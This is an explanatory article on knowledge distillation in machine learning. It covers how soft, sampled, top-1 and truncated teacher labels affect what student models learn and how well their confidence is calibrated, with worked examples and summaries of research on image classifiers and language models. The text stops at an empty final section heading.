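# Dark knowledge in teacher soft labels and the transfer of calibration to student models

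## Soft labels, hard labels and calibration

Knowledge distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. The student is usually smaller and cheaper to run. How much it can learn depends on whether it imitates the teacher's probabilities over every possible answer or only the teacher's answers. The probabilities also show how uncertain the teacher was and which other answers it nearly gave. In a chat model, one of those other answers may be a refusal.

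A language model writes text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of a word), and before each token it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Take the prompt "The capital of Australia is" and suppose, to keep the arithmetic small, that the vocabulary has only five tokens. Real vocabularies have tens of thousands or more. An invented teacher gives Canberra 0.70, Sydney 0.20, Melbourne 0.06, Perth 0.03 and Paris 0.01. A developer can turn this one prediction into a training target in several ways:

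| Next token | Soft label | Top-1 label | Sampled label (one draw) | Truncated label (K = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.70 | 1 | 0 | 0.78 |
| Sydney | 0.20 | 0 | 1 | 0.22 |
| Melbourne | 0.06 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Perth | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Paris | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A soft label is the teacher's whole probability distribution over tokens. A truncated label keeps only the K most probable tokens and usually rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, which is why Canberra rises from 0.70 to 0.78. A hard label is a single token with no probabilities. A top-1 hard label is the teacher's most probable token, which is always Canberra in this example. A sampled hard label is drawn at random according to the teacher's probabilities. The table shows a draw of Sydney, which happens about one time in five.

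Over many draws, sampled labels reproduce the 70/20/6/3/1 split. Wang, Lv Kacuila and colleagues (2026), in *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation*, note that on average they set the student the same goal as soft labels do under the most common loss, although with finite data and a small student the results can still differ. Top-1 labels never average out this way. A million of them would give no hint that Sydney was ever in the running. (The literature is loose with the word "hard". Wang and colleagues mean a token sampled from the teacher, while older papers often mean the correct answer from the dataset.)

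A developer who owns both models can pick any column of the table, but one training a student on another company's closed model often gets only its text, and so only hard labels. Even developers with full access tend to truncate the teacher's distribution, because computing and handling a probability for every token at every position takes a lot of resources. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026), for example, keeps only 16 tokens per position.

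### Where the idea came from

Distillation predates large language models. *Model compression* (Buciluǎ, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil, 2006) addressed a practical problem with the best classifiers of the time, which were often ensembles of hundreds or thousands of models. These ensembles took too much storage space for a handheld organizer and too much computation for a hearing aid or a large search engine. Ba and Caruana later described the 2006 method in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* The researchers ran unlabeled data through the ensemble, recorded its scores, and trained one small network on those scores instead of on the original labels. The small networks had 1,000 times fewer parameters and were often just as accurate.

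Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) gave the method its present name in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* and added a temperature setting, explained below. They also coined the term "dark knowledge", using it in a set of slides, *Dark knowledge*, to mean what a teacher's probabilities for answers other than its first choice reveal about how it generalizes. In the toy example, the dark knowledge is that Sydney is a much more likely mistake than Paris.

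### Logits, temperature and entropy

The probabilities in the table come from a last step of arithmetic. The network itself outputs one raw score per token, the logit $z_i$, and a function called the softmax converts the scores:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Softmax exponentiates every logit, then divides each result by their total so that the probabilities add up to 1. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. In Ba and Caruana's example, the logits [10, 20, 30] and [−10, 0, 10] produce identical probabilities.

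$T$ is the temperature, normally 1. A higher value flattens the distribution and a lower one sharpens it. At $T = 2$, the toy teacher's probability for Canberra falls from 0.70 to 0.46 and Paris rises from 0.01 to about 0.06. At $T = 0.5$, Canberra rises to 0.92. The order of the tokens never changes, so the top answer stays the same. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) also shows that raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling gives the same result, so a developer who has only the teacher's probabilities can change the temperature without the logits.

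Hinton and colleagues raised the temperature of both teacher and student during training, so that the tiny probabilities became large enough to affect the student, and then set the student's temperature back to 1 for use. Raising the temperature seems to matter less with language models. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, tried temperatures of 1, 1.5 and 2 for machine translation and found that 1 worked best. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, also settled on 1.

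Entropy puts a number on how spread out a distribution is:

$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, so a hard label has zero entropy however unsure the teacher was. It is largest when every token has the same probability. The toy teacher's entropy is 0.89 (with natural logarithms), out of a possible 1.61 for five tokens, and raising the temperature to 2 increases it to 1.36. Mattei and Loureiro prove that the entropy of a single prediction increases with temperature, but they warn that the variety of whole passages a language model writes does not necessarily do so.

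### Two ways to measure the mismatch

Training on soft labels needs a number for how far the student's distribution $q$ is from the teacher's distribution $p$. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and it comes in two directions. Forward KL is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

and it penalizes the student for missing options that the teacher considers likely. Reverse KL is

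$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_i q_i \log \frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

and it penalizes the student for adding options that the teacher considers unlikely. The only change is whose probabilities do the weighting, but it can reverse a verdict. Suppose a narrow student puts 0.96 on Canberra and 0.01 on each of the other cities. A muddled student puts 0.50 on Canberra, 0.15 on Sydney, 0.05 each on Melbourne and Perth, and 0.25 on Paris. Forward KL comes to 0.52 for the narrow student and 0.26 for the muddled one, so the muddled student counts as the better copy. Reverse KL comes to 0.24 and 0.61, and now the narrow student wins easily.

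A student with enough capacity could drive both forward and reverse KL divergence to zero by matching the teacher exactly. Small students usually can't, so it matters which direction of KL they are trained to minimize. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) explain in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models* that forward KL forces the student to cover everything the teacher might produce, so the student may assign substantial probability to tokens the teacher would hardly ever generate. Reverse KL avoids much of that but makes the output less varied. In their experiments, the best choice depended on the task.

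Many papers write the forward KL objective as a cross-entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \log q_i$. This equals forward KL plus the teacher's entropy, which does not depend on the student, so minimizing one minimizes the other.

### Who writes the text

All of this concerns the prediction of a single token. A response may contain hundreds of tokens, and each prediction depends on the tokens before it, which either the teacher or the student must generate.

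In sequence distillation, the teacher writes the whole response and the student trains on it as ordinary text, without probabilities. Kim and Rush introduced the method for translation. They trained a teacher, had it translate the training set, kept its highest-scoring translation of each sentence (or the best that an approximate search could find), and trained the student on the result. This amounts to a top-1 label for an entire sentence. In their German–English measurements, the chosen sentence held on average only 1.3% of the teacher's probability, and the student never saw the translations that held the rest. The students still did well, and the best ran 10 times faster than the teacher with little loss in quality. Developers can also sample the teacher's responses at random, which makes every token in them a sampled label.

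In on-policy distillation, the student rather than the teacher writes the response, and the teacher's probabilities at each position of that text are the target. Agarwal and colleagues wanted to fix a mismatch between training and use. After its first mistake, a student trained only on the teacher's text has to continue from text unlike what it was trained on, and its errors can build up. *On-Policy Distillation*, a post from the AI company Thinking Machines, compares learning from the teacher's text to watching a chess grandmaster, whose excellent moves come in positions a novice rarely reaches. On-policy distillation is closer to having a strong player grade each of the novice's own moves.

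On-policy distillation has become common. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) lists Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 among the model families whose developers use it, usually with reverse KL. The paper also describes how much of the teacher's distribution each variant uses. Some variants compare the full vocabulary. The one that needs the least compute uses only the token $y$ that the student wrote and computes $\log q(y) - \log p(y)$, which averages out to the reverse KL over many samples. Truncated variants fall in between and compare only K tokens, often the student's most probable ones rather than the teacher's. They can therefore miss a token that the teacher favors but the student gives almost no probability.

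Every variant needs the teacher's probabilities on text that another model wrote. A developer who can only collect a closed model's responses doesn't have those probabilities, so they are limited to sequence distillation.

### Calibration and how to score it

A model is calibrated when its confidence, the probability it gives to its top answer, matches its accuracy. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions, each made with a confidence of 0.8. If the model is calibrated, about 80 of them should be right.

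The standard score is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The evaluator sorts $n$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence, so that predictions between, say, 0.85 and 0.95 land together in a bin $B_m$, and computes

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

where acc is the share of correct answers in the bin and conf is the average confidence. It is the average gap between the two, with larger bins counting for more. If a model makes 100 predictions at 90% confidence and gets 70 right, the gap is 0.20, and so is the ECE. Add another 100 predictions at 60% confidence with 60 right, and that bin has no gap, so the ECE falls to 0.10. The overconfident half is exactly as overconfident as before.

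Guo and colleagues found that a 110-layer image classifier was more accurate than an old 5-layer one but much more overconfident. They corrected this with temperature scaling, which fits a single value of $T$ on held-out data after training. This changes the model's confidence but not the order in which it ranks the answers, so its predictions stay the same. A student could therefore match its teacher's accuracy exactly and still be badly calibrated.

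ECE has three limitations as a measure of distillation. As Busbridge and colleagues point out, the usual version uses only the top prediction and ignores the probabilities below it. A student that puts 0.70 on Canberra and 0.30 on Paris gets the same ECE as a perfect copy of the toy teacher, so a low ECE is no evidence that the student learned the dark knowledge. A low ECE also doesn't show that the student's confidence is useful. A model that reports 70% confidence on every question and is right on 70% of them has an ECE of zero, but its confidence can't separate its good answers from its bad ones. Finally, ECE compares the student's confidence with its accuracy rather than with the teacher's confidence, so Busbridge and colleagues built a variant that measures the gap between the student's confidence and the teacher's on the same predictions.

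### Confidence in the probabilities and confidence in the words

ECE is normally computed from token-level confidence, the probability that a model assigns to its own next token or answer. This works well for multiple-choice questions, where a single letter is the whole answer, but less well for open questions. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, give the example of a model asked for the capital of France, which might begin with "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". The probability of the first token is then a poor measure of how sure the model is of the city. They instead sample many responses, group them by meaning, and use the largest group's share as the confidence. By that measure, models that had only learned to predict text were well calibrated, but instruction tuning with reinforcement learning (training that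 rewards preferred responses) broke the calibration.

Stated confidence is what a model writes about its own certainty, such as "I'm about 90% sure" or "I think it's Canberra, but check". The model generates these words like any other output, so it may be nearly certain to produce the token "90" and still give the right answer only half the time when it does. If a developer collects a teacher's responses as plain text, the training data includes every "I think" and every percentage, but not the token probabilities behind them.

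## What a full distribution says about the near misses

A teacher that classifies photographs may be almost certain that a picture shows a BMW, but it still gives every other label some probability, and these probabilities vary widely. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, the teacher is unlikely to mistake the BMW for a garbage truck, but that mistake is many times more probable than mistaking it for a carrot. The hard label "BMW" contains no information about trucks or carrots. The ratio between their probabilities reflects what the teacher has learned about which things look alike, and a student that copies the ratio gets some of that knowledge without having to learn it from examples.

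The probabilities a teacher gives to the wrong classes also differ between pictures that share a label. If a handwritten 2 looks slightly like a 3, the teacher might give it a one-in-a-million chance of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion chance of being a 7. It might reverse those probabilities for a 2 that looks slightly like a 7.

### How temperature makes small probabilities count

At the normal temperature of 1, training barely pushes the student to learn any of this. If 2, 3 and 7 were the only digits and a student swapped the probabilities of the two near misses for the first picture, the forward KL would be about 0.000007. With both models at temperature 4, the teacher's probabilities become roughly 96.4% for the 2, 3.0% for the 3 and 0.5% for the 7, and the same swap gives a forward KL of about 0.043, more than 6,000 times as much. The ratio between the near misses shrinks from 1,000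 to about 5.6, but it now has a real effect on the loss.

Hinton and colleagues work out what happens as the temperature keeps rising. Write $z_i$ for the student's logits, $v_i$ for the teacher's, and $q_i$ and $p_i$ for the softened probabilities. The gradient, which determines how hard training pushes on each of the student's logits, is

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial z_i} = \frac{1}{T}(q_i - p_i) \approx \frac{1}{NT^2}(z_i - v_i)$$

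where $N$ is the number of classes. The approximation holds when $T$ is large compared with the logits and each model's logits average zero. At high temperatures, then, the student is simply matching the teacher's logits, including those of the most absurd answers. At lower temperatures it mostly ignores the absurd ones. It isn't obvious which is better. Those logits may hold useful knowledge, but the teacher's own training hardly constrained them, so they may also be noise.

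In the digit experiments described below, the best temperature depended on the student's size. With 300 or more units in each of the student's two hidden layers, every temperature above 8 worked about equally well. With only 30 units per layer, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 were clearly best, which suggests that a very small student does better when it ignores the least likely answers.

Developers often train on the correct labels and the soft labels together. Because of the $T^2$ in the formula, raising the temperature would shrink the soft labels' influence, so developers multiply the soft loss by $T^2$ to compensate.

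### A student that never saw a 3

The digits come from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten numerals. A large network trained on all 60,000 training images made 67 errors on the test set. A smaller network trained on the correct labels alone made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's soft labels at a temperature of 20, it made 74 errors.

Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student made 206 errors, 133 of them on the 1,010 test images of a 3, so it recognized most 3s without having seen one in training. Most of its mistakes occurred because the bias for the class "3" (a constant that the network adds to that class's logit) was much too low. After the researchers raised it by 3.5, the student made 109 errors and got 98.6% of the 3s right. They chose 3.5 because it worked best on the test set, so these results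 somewhat overstate the student's accuracy.

The student could do this because the teacher's labels for other digits still showed which 2s, 5s and 8s looked somewhat like 3s. It couldn't learn from those labels how often to expect a 3. A harsher version of the test also showed that the student learned resemblances much better than base rates. A student trained only on 7s and 8s got 47.3% of the test digits wrong, and this fell to 13.2% once the researchers lowered the biases for those two classes.

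The speech experiment tested soft labels on scarce data. The model had to identify which of 14,000 speech sounds a short slice of audio belonged to. When trained on the full dataset, about 2,000 hours of English, it got 58.9% of the test slices right. With hard labels on only 3% of the data, the same model peaked at 44.5% and then got sharply worse, so the researchers had to stop training early. With soft labels on that 3%, it settled at 57.0% without early stopping.

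The soft labels in this experiment came from a model trained on all of the data, so they carried information from the 97% that the student never saw. And since hard labels led to severe overfitting, some of the gain may have come from the softness of the labels alone, regardless of the ratios between their probabilities. The paper reports the experiment under the heading "Soft Targets as Regularizers" (a regularizer is anything that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely).

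### Do soft labels mainly prevent overfitting?

Any soft label, informative or not, discourages a student from pushing its confidence toward 100% on every training example. Label smoothing gets this effect without a teacher. It takes a fraction $\alpha$ of the probability away from the correct answer and spreads it evenly over all $K$ answers:

$$y_k^{\mathrm{LS}} = (1-\alpha)\,y_k + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

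With $\alpha = 0.1$ and the five cities of the earlier example, Canberra gets 0.92 and the other four get 0.02 each. Paris gets the same probability as Sydney, even though Sydney is the more reasonable mistake, so the label is soft but contains no dark knowledge.

*Revisiting Knowledge Distillation via Label Smoothing Regularization* (2019) argues that distillation is largely a learned version of label smoothing. In its experiments, a poorly trained teacher that was much less accurate than the student still improved the student significantly, and a student could also improve its own teacher. The paper concludes that the regularizing effect is "equally or even more important" than information about similar categories. Its teacher-free method, in which a model learns from itself or from a hand-designed distribution, raised accuracy on ImageNet by up to 0.65%.

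The bad-teacher result is weaker evidence than it looks. A teacher can often be wrong about the top answer and still rank the near misses sensibly, so low accuracy doesn't mean its labels were uninformative. A better test would compare labels that are equally soft but differ in the information they carry.

In *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019) trained small image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes. They measured the softness of all the labels in the same way, as the share of probability on wrong answers. Students of a teacher trained without label smoothing did better than students trained directly with label smoothing and no teacher. Training the teacher with label smoothing made it more accurate, but its students then did no better than the students without a teacher, and sometimes did worse.

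Their explanation is that smoothing trains the teacher to treat every wrong class as equally wrong, which erases the relations among wrong answers and makes its representations of all examples of a class more alike. In an ordinary ImageNet classifier, the internal representations of some poodles were slightly closer than others to those of the tench, a fish. Label smoothing almost eliminated that variation. Müller and colleagues also estimated how much information the gap between two of the teacher's logits carried about which of 600 training images it was processing. As training went on, especially with smoothing, this fell toward one bit, enough to identify only the class, which a hard label already provides.

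"When Does Label Smoothing Help?" reports the same problem on MNIST. A teacher trained without label smoothing had a 0.67% error rate and its student 0.74%, while a teacher trained with it had 0.59% and its student 0.91%. That last student still did far better than the small network Hinton and colleagues trained without a teacher, which made 146 errors, or about 1.46%. Comparing across two papers is rough, but it suggests that on an easy task much of the gain from distillation doesn't depend on the near misses.

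Label smoothing in the teacher does not always harm the student. *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation* (2021) reports that students of teachers trained with smoothing fit the training data less closely but were about as accurate or more accurate on new data. In those experiments, more accurate teachers tended to produce better students, with or without smoothing.

Accuracy may be a poor way to settle the dispute, since both mechanisms can raise it. In *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022) looked for other traits that a student could only have got from its teacher. They trained an ImageNet teacher on pictures with randomly altered colors, after which it gave the same answer whatever the color for 92.5% of test images. A student trained alone on normal pictures did so for 71.3%, and a student that also learned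 from the teacher's soft labels did so for 82.1%. This gain shrank considerably when the teacher had no color training.

They also made soft labels without a teacher, by adding random noise to the correct label and applying a softmax. Students trained this way reached 70.49% accuracy, against 70.04% for a student trained alone and 71.10% for one with the real teacher. These uninformative labels therefore produced a bit over 40% of the real teacher's accuracy gain, but they barely improved the student's tolerance of color changes.

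Traits can transfer even when accuracy doesn't improve. In one setting, the distilled student was slightly less accurate than the independent one (69.23% against 70.03%), but images designed to fool the teacher still fooled the distilled student more often. Transfer was much weaker when the teacher was a transformer and the student a convolutional network, two quite different designs.

A teacher's soft labels for normal pictures can also teach a student about altered ones. Ojha and colleagues explain this with a linear classifier, which draws a straight boundary between two classes. From a hard label, the student learns only which side of the boundary an example is on, and many boundaries fit. A soft label also gives the example's distance from the teacher's boundary. With $m$ input features, $m+1$ independent examples are enough to determine the teacher's boundary, including in regions where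 the student has no examples. Real networks aren't linear, but the researchers found that distillation generally brought students' boundaries closer to the teacher's, most noticeably on types of image that the students had never seen.

In these experiments, preventing overfitting accounts for a good part of the accuracy gain, perhaps most of it on easy tasks. It doesn't explain how a student recognizes a digit missing from its training data or learns its teacher's invariance to color.

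### Soft labels as estimates of the true probabilities

*A Statistical Perspective on Distillation* (Menon, Rawat and colleagues, 2021) partly merges the two explanations. Some examples have no single right label. Suppose 70% of blurry photos of a certain kind show a cat and 30% show a dog. These are the true class probabilities, which statisticians call Bayes probabilities. An ordinary dataset has one label per photo, in effect a single draw from the 70/30 split.

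Suppose the student predicts 70/30. Its loss is 0.36 if the draw was "cat" and 1.20 if it was "dog". With a teacher that supplied the true probabilities, the loss would be 0.61 every time, which is the average of the two weighted by those probabilities. Both kinds of label are right on average, but the hard label adds random noise, and with few examples the student partly fits that noise. Menon and colleagues prove that using true probabilities as labels never increases the variance of the training objective. Using them makes no difference when the label was never in doubt. In a simulation with known probabilities, using them as labels helped a simple classifier most when training data were scarce, which fits the speech result.

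Real teachers only estimate these probabilities. For a student $f$ trained on $N$ examples, the paper bounds the expected squared gap between the training objective $\tilde R(f)$ and the loss $R(f)$ that the student would really have on new data:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\tilde R(f) - R(f))^2\bigr] \le \frac{1}{N}\,\mathbb{V}\bigl[p^t(x)^\top \ell(f(x))\bigr] + O\bigl(\mathbb{E}\,\|p^t(x) - p^*(x)\|_2\bigr)^2$$

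Here $p^t$ is the teacher's distribution, $p^*$ is the true one, and $\ell$ is the student's loss for each possible label. The first term is noise that shrinks as examples accumulate. The second is the teacher's error, which more data for the student won't remove.

On this view, the best teacher is the one whose probabilities are closest to the true ones, and it may not be the most accurate. The researchers trained teachers with 8 to 56 layers on CIFAR-100. Deeper teachers were more accurate, but their probabilities got worse beyond 14 layers, and the 14-layer teacher produced the most accurate student. The 2026 paper *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers* also found that teachers closer to the true probabilities led to steadier training and more accurate students.

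The theory also helps explain the label-smoothing results. A smoothed teacher gives all wrong answers the same probability, which is a bad estimate of the true probabilities even if its confidence in the top answer is right. Müller and colleagues found that smoothing can make that confidence much more accurate, cutting a network's ECE from 0.150 to 0.024 on the 100-class photos. Menon and colleagues suggest judging a teacher by its calibration error or its log loss (the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the correct answer) on held-out data. Log loss looks like the safer choice, because smoothing improved ECE but worsened log loss in a translation experiment by Müller and colleagues.

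However, the argument favors teachers whose uncertainty reflects real ambiguity in the data rather than gaps in what they learned. Australia has only one capital, so if the toy teacher puts 0.20 on Sydney because it learned the fact poorly, that 0.20 is an error in the student's target. A student that matches the target closely will copy the error.

### More accurate doubt at the same accuracy

If soft labels carry information about uncertainty, they could help a student model without raising its accuracy. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, using human annotators in place of a teacher model. Their datasets have several human judgments per item, so the soft label is the share of annotators who chose each answer, and the hard label is the majority vote. They trained a small classifier on top of a frozen pretrained network, with ten random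 seeds for each kind of label.

| Dataset | Accuracy, soft | Accuracy, hard | KL from annotators, soft | KL from annotators, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard CIFAR-10 images | 78.1% | 78.5% | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| ChaosNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 55.3% | 51.8% | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| POPQUORN (how polite is this text?) | 52.0% | 52.0% | 0.36 | 0.43 |

On the images, which the researchers selected to include many that people disagree about, the difference in accuracy between the two kinds of label was well within chance. But the students trained on soft labels made predictions much closer to the human distribution, and their uncertainty matched the annotators' disagreement better. The correlation between the entropy of the model's prediction and that of the annotators' votes rose from 0.35 to 0.49. On ChaosNLI, where each item had 100 annotators, it rose from 0.13 to 0.28, which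 is still low.

KL improved less on text (13% and 16%) than on the images (32%). (The paper gives 32% as its average across datasets, but its results table supports that figure only for the images.) Singh and colleagues also had the advantage of annotators' votes, which are direct evidence of ambiguity when annotators disagree, whereas in distillation the teacher's probabilities mix ambiguity with the teacher's own mistakes.

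### What carries over to language models

Unlike digit recognition, language modeling often has no single right answer for the next token. Busbridge and colleagues tried temperatures from 0.5 to 10 with students of 198 million to 1.82 billion parameters, and 1 was best at every size. Temperatures below 1 hurt, and so did temperatures above 3, particularly for the smaller students. They argue that an image classifier's near misses need amplifying because one correct answer dominates its output, whereas a language model's distribution is already spread over many valid continuations, and the student should learn that spread.

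Vocabulary size probably matters too. Suppose a teacher puts 0.90 on one answer and spreads the rest evenly. With ten classes, raising the temperature to 3 leaves the top answer with about 32% of the probability. With Busbridge and colleagues' vocabulary of 32,168 tokens, it leaves about 0.2%, so nearly all of the student's training goes toward matching the teacher on tokens that the teacher would almost never produce. Real distributions aren't this even, but a long tail of implausible tokens has the same kind of effect.

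So the full distribution at temperature 1 looks like the natural target for a language model, and it gave Busbridge and colleagues better-calibrated students than top-1 labels did. But Wang and colleagues found that students trained on both soft labels and sampled hard labels scored better on benchmarks than students trained on either alone, even though the sampled labels contain no information that the soft ones lack. The loss is a weighted average of the two, $\lambda\,\ell_{\text{soft}} + (1-\lambda)\,\ell_{\text{hard}}$.

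In experiments, mixing in hard labels made the student imitate its teacher less closely on text written by the teacher, and more closely only on text the student wrote itself. The gap between these two imitation errors is called exposure bias, and the mixture reduced it by more than enough to make up for the worse fit on the teacher's text.

Their explanation divides the points in a text into two types. At a "bridge", the next token has to be exact. Writing a minus sign for a plus sign can ruin the rest of a derivation. At a "garden", several tokens will do, as when "great" replaces "excellent". To make this precise, they imagine forcing the teacher to write token $a$ after a given stretch of text $s$, and then letting it continue normally. The sensitivity of that point to that token is

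$$\kappa(a \mid s) = \frac{L_{\text{forced}} - L_{\text{free}}}{r(s)}$$

Here $L_{\text{free}}$ is the student's average mismatch with the teacher on text that the teacher generates freely, $L_{\text{forced}}$ is the same average when the token is forced, and $r(s)$ is how often the teacher reaches $s$. A point is a bridge if the sum of $\kappa$ over all tokens exceeds some threshold.

Soft labels suit gardens because they keep the student's choices varied, but at bridges they can leave the student with too much probability on tokens that would derail it. Hard labels concentrate the student's probability on fewer tokens, which is safer at bridges but makes gardens monotonous. A mixture can do reasonably well at both. This argument applies only when the student is imperfect and the data is limited. A student that copied the teacher exactly would have no exposure bias to reduce, and with enough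 draws, sampled labels would reproduce the teacher's spread at bridges too.

The risk-guided version also modified the hard-label loss to try to make the student sharper at bridges.

| Training labels | Llama, 8B teacher to 1B student | Qwen, 7B teacher to 3B student |
|---|---|---|
| Hard only | 16.4 | 52.5 |
| Soft only | 23.3 | 51.9 |
| Fixed mixture | 24.2 | 53.6 |
| Risk-guided mixture | 26.3 | 55.2 |

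The fixed mixture gained only one or two points over the better of the two pure methods, but the advantage recurred across model families and loss functions. It also beat on-policy distillation by 1.43% on average in the Qwen setting, with about a tenth of the training resources. The theory is less conclusive than the scores because it concerns an upper limit on exposure bias, and lowering that limit doesn't guarantee less exposure bias. The mechanism has some direct support. Two other versions of the method give soft labels less weight wherever the teacher is confident or has low entropy, on the assumption that those points are bridges, and reversing these rules lowered performance.

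The confidence rule does nearly the opposite of what Hinton and colleagues did with digits. They raised the temperature to recover the near misses behind a confident answer, while Wang and colleagues give those near misses less weight so that the student won't write them. Their benchmarks score answers as right or wrong, so a student gets no credit for being uncertain when it should be. Students trained on hard labels had lower entropy than those trained on soft labels, and the mixture fell in between, so part of the improvement comes from making students more confident than soft labels alone would.

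Busbridge and colleagues mixed the soft labels with the real next token from the dataset and saw little benefit. The student's loss hardly changed as long as the soft labels had more than half the weight, and giving them less helped only when the teacher was particularly weak. The two findings are compatible because Busbridge and colleagues measured how well the student predicted existing text. That measure can't detect exposure bias, which appears only when the student has to continue from its own words.

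## How the training loss sets the student's confidence

Training changes a student's probabilities by nudging its logits, so what a label teaches depends on how hard it pushes each logit and where the pushing stops. Let $t_i$ be the probability that the label gives token $i$, $q_i$ the student's probability and $z_i$ the student's logit. The cross-entropy loss is $L = -\sum_i t_i \log q_i$. Softmax makes $\log q_i$ equal to $z_i$ minus a term that depends on all the logits, and a small increase in $z_j$ raises that term by $q_j$ times the increase. Adding up the effects on the loss gives

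$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_j} = \Bigl(\sum_i t_i\Bigr)\, q_j - t_j$$

When the label's probabilities add up to 1, this gradient is $q_j - t_j$, the student's probability minus the label's. Training lowers a logit if the student gives that token more probability than the label does, and raises it if the student gives less. The gradient is zero for every logit only when the student and the label agree on every token. With a soft label, a student that can match its teacher therefore ends at the teacher's probabilities $p_j$, including those for near misses.

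A sampled label puts all its probability on one token, so each draw pushes the student toward certainty in that token. But the teacher samples token $j$ with probability $p_j$, so the gradient on the student's logit for $j$ averages $q_j - p_j$ over many draws, the same as with the soft label. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (Zhao, Xin and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes training on teacher-sampled text as the hard-label form of forward KL. The equivalence requires sampling at temperature 1, because any other temperature draws from a different distribution.

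With a top-1 label, the target token for a given context is always the same, so training never shifts probability to another token the teacher might have sampled. The gradient on the target token's logit, $q_j - 1$, reaches zero only when the student gives that token a probability of 1, which a softmax cannot do with finite logits. Longer training therefore keeps raising the student's confidence, which fits a finding by Busbridge and colleagues that more training data made the calibration of top-1 students worse.

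### Why truncation inflates the tokens it keeps

Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Logit Sampling*, used this gradient to work out what truncated labels do. Suppose a developer keeps the teacher's K most probable tokens, which together hold a share $S$ of the probability, and drops the rest without rescaling. The label now adds up to $S$ instead of 1, and the gradient becomes

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_j} = \begin{cases} S\,q_j - p_j & \text{if token } j \text{ is among the K} \\ S\,q_j & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

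The second line is always positive, so training pushes the probability of every dropped token toward zero. The probabilities of the kept tokens settle where the first line is zero, at $q_j = p_j / S$, which is higher than the teacher's $p_j$. Rescaling the label to sum to 1 only multiplies the whole gradient by $1/S$, so the student reaches the same inflated probabilities whether or not the developer rescales.

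Anshumann and colleagues prove that, for a single prediction, no other choice of K tokens, once rescaled, has a smaller total absolute error than the top K. But the error always favors the tokens the teacher rates most likely, so it doesn't average out over many predictions. They propose drawing 50 tokens at random from the teacher's distribution at each position instead, and using their frequencies as the label. This gives about 12 distinct tokens. Any one such label is noisier than a top-12 label, but the labels average to the teacher's distribution.

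For a 300-million-parameter student on one batch of text, the gradient from top-12 labels pointed 58 degrees away from the full-label gradient and was 2.4 times as long. Keeping the top 300 tokens reduced the angle to 30 degrees. With 12 randomly drawn tokens, the angle was 4 degrees and the length matched that of the full-label gradient.

A simpler repair adds one extra option to the truncated label, a "ghost token" that holds all of the teacher's leftover probability. The kept tokens then get the same gradient as with the full label, and the student's total probability for the dropped tokens matches the teacher's, so truncation no longer inflates the student's confidence in the top answer. The student still learns no dark knowledge about the tail, because the label doesn't specify how to divide that total among the dropped tokens.

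### One prediction, five labels

Suppose a teacher gives three possible answers probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the answers are correct in 70%, 20% and 10% of such cases. Suppose also that the student has enough capacity and data to reach the point where the training loss no longer changes its probabilities.

| Training label | Student's final probabilities | Top confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
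|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full soft label | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.70 | 70% | 0 |
| Sampled at temperature 1 | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.70 | 70% | 0 |
| Truncated (K = 2) | 0.78, 0.22, 0 | 0.78 | 70% | 0.08 |
| Sampled at temperature 0.5 | 0.91, 0.07, 0.02 | 0.91 | 70% | 0.21 |
| Top-1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 70% | 0.30 |

All five students choose the first answer, so they all score 70% on an accuracy benchmark. The last column is the ECE because each student's predictions all fall into one bin.

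The student's miscalibration comes mostly from bias in how the developer chooses the label, not from the label's hardness. A hard label sampled at temperature 1 produces a perfectly calibrated student, while the soft top-2 label produces an overconfident one. Sampling at temperature 0.5 instead of 1 raises the student's confidence from 0.70 to 0.91, even though the training data has the same format, with one token per position and no probabilities attached.

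That case arises in practice. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) describes lower temperatures and truncated sampling as standard methods that improve the quality of generated text but reduce its variety. A developer who generates a teacher's responses with such settings builds the bias into the student's training set.

Hard labels are less reliable when data is limited. In ten random samples, the first answer's share typically differs from its probability of 0.70 by about 0.14, and a student that trains repeatedly on one response per prompt may memorize it. The table also assumes a calibrated teacher, because a student that matches an overconfident teacher will be overconfident too.

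### When the student cannot match the teacher

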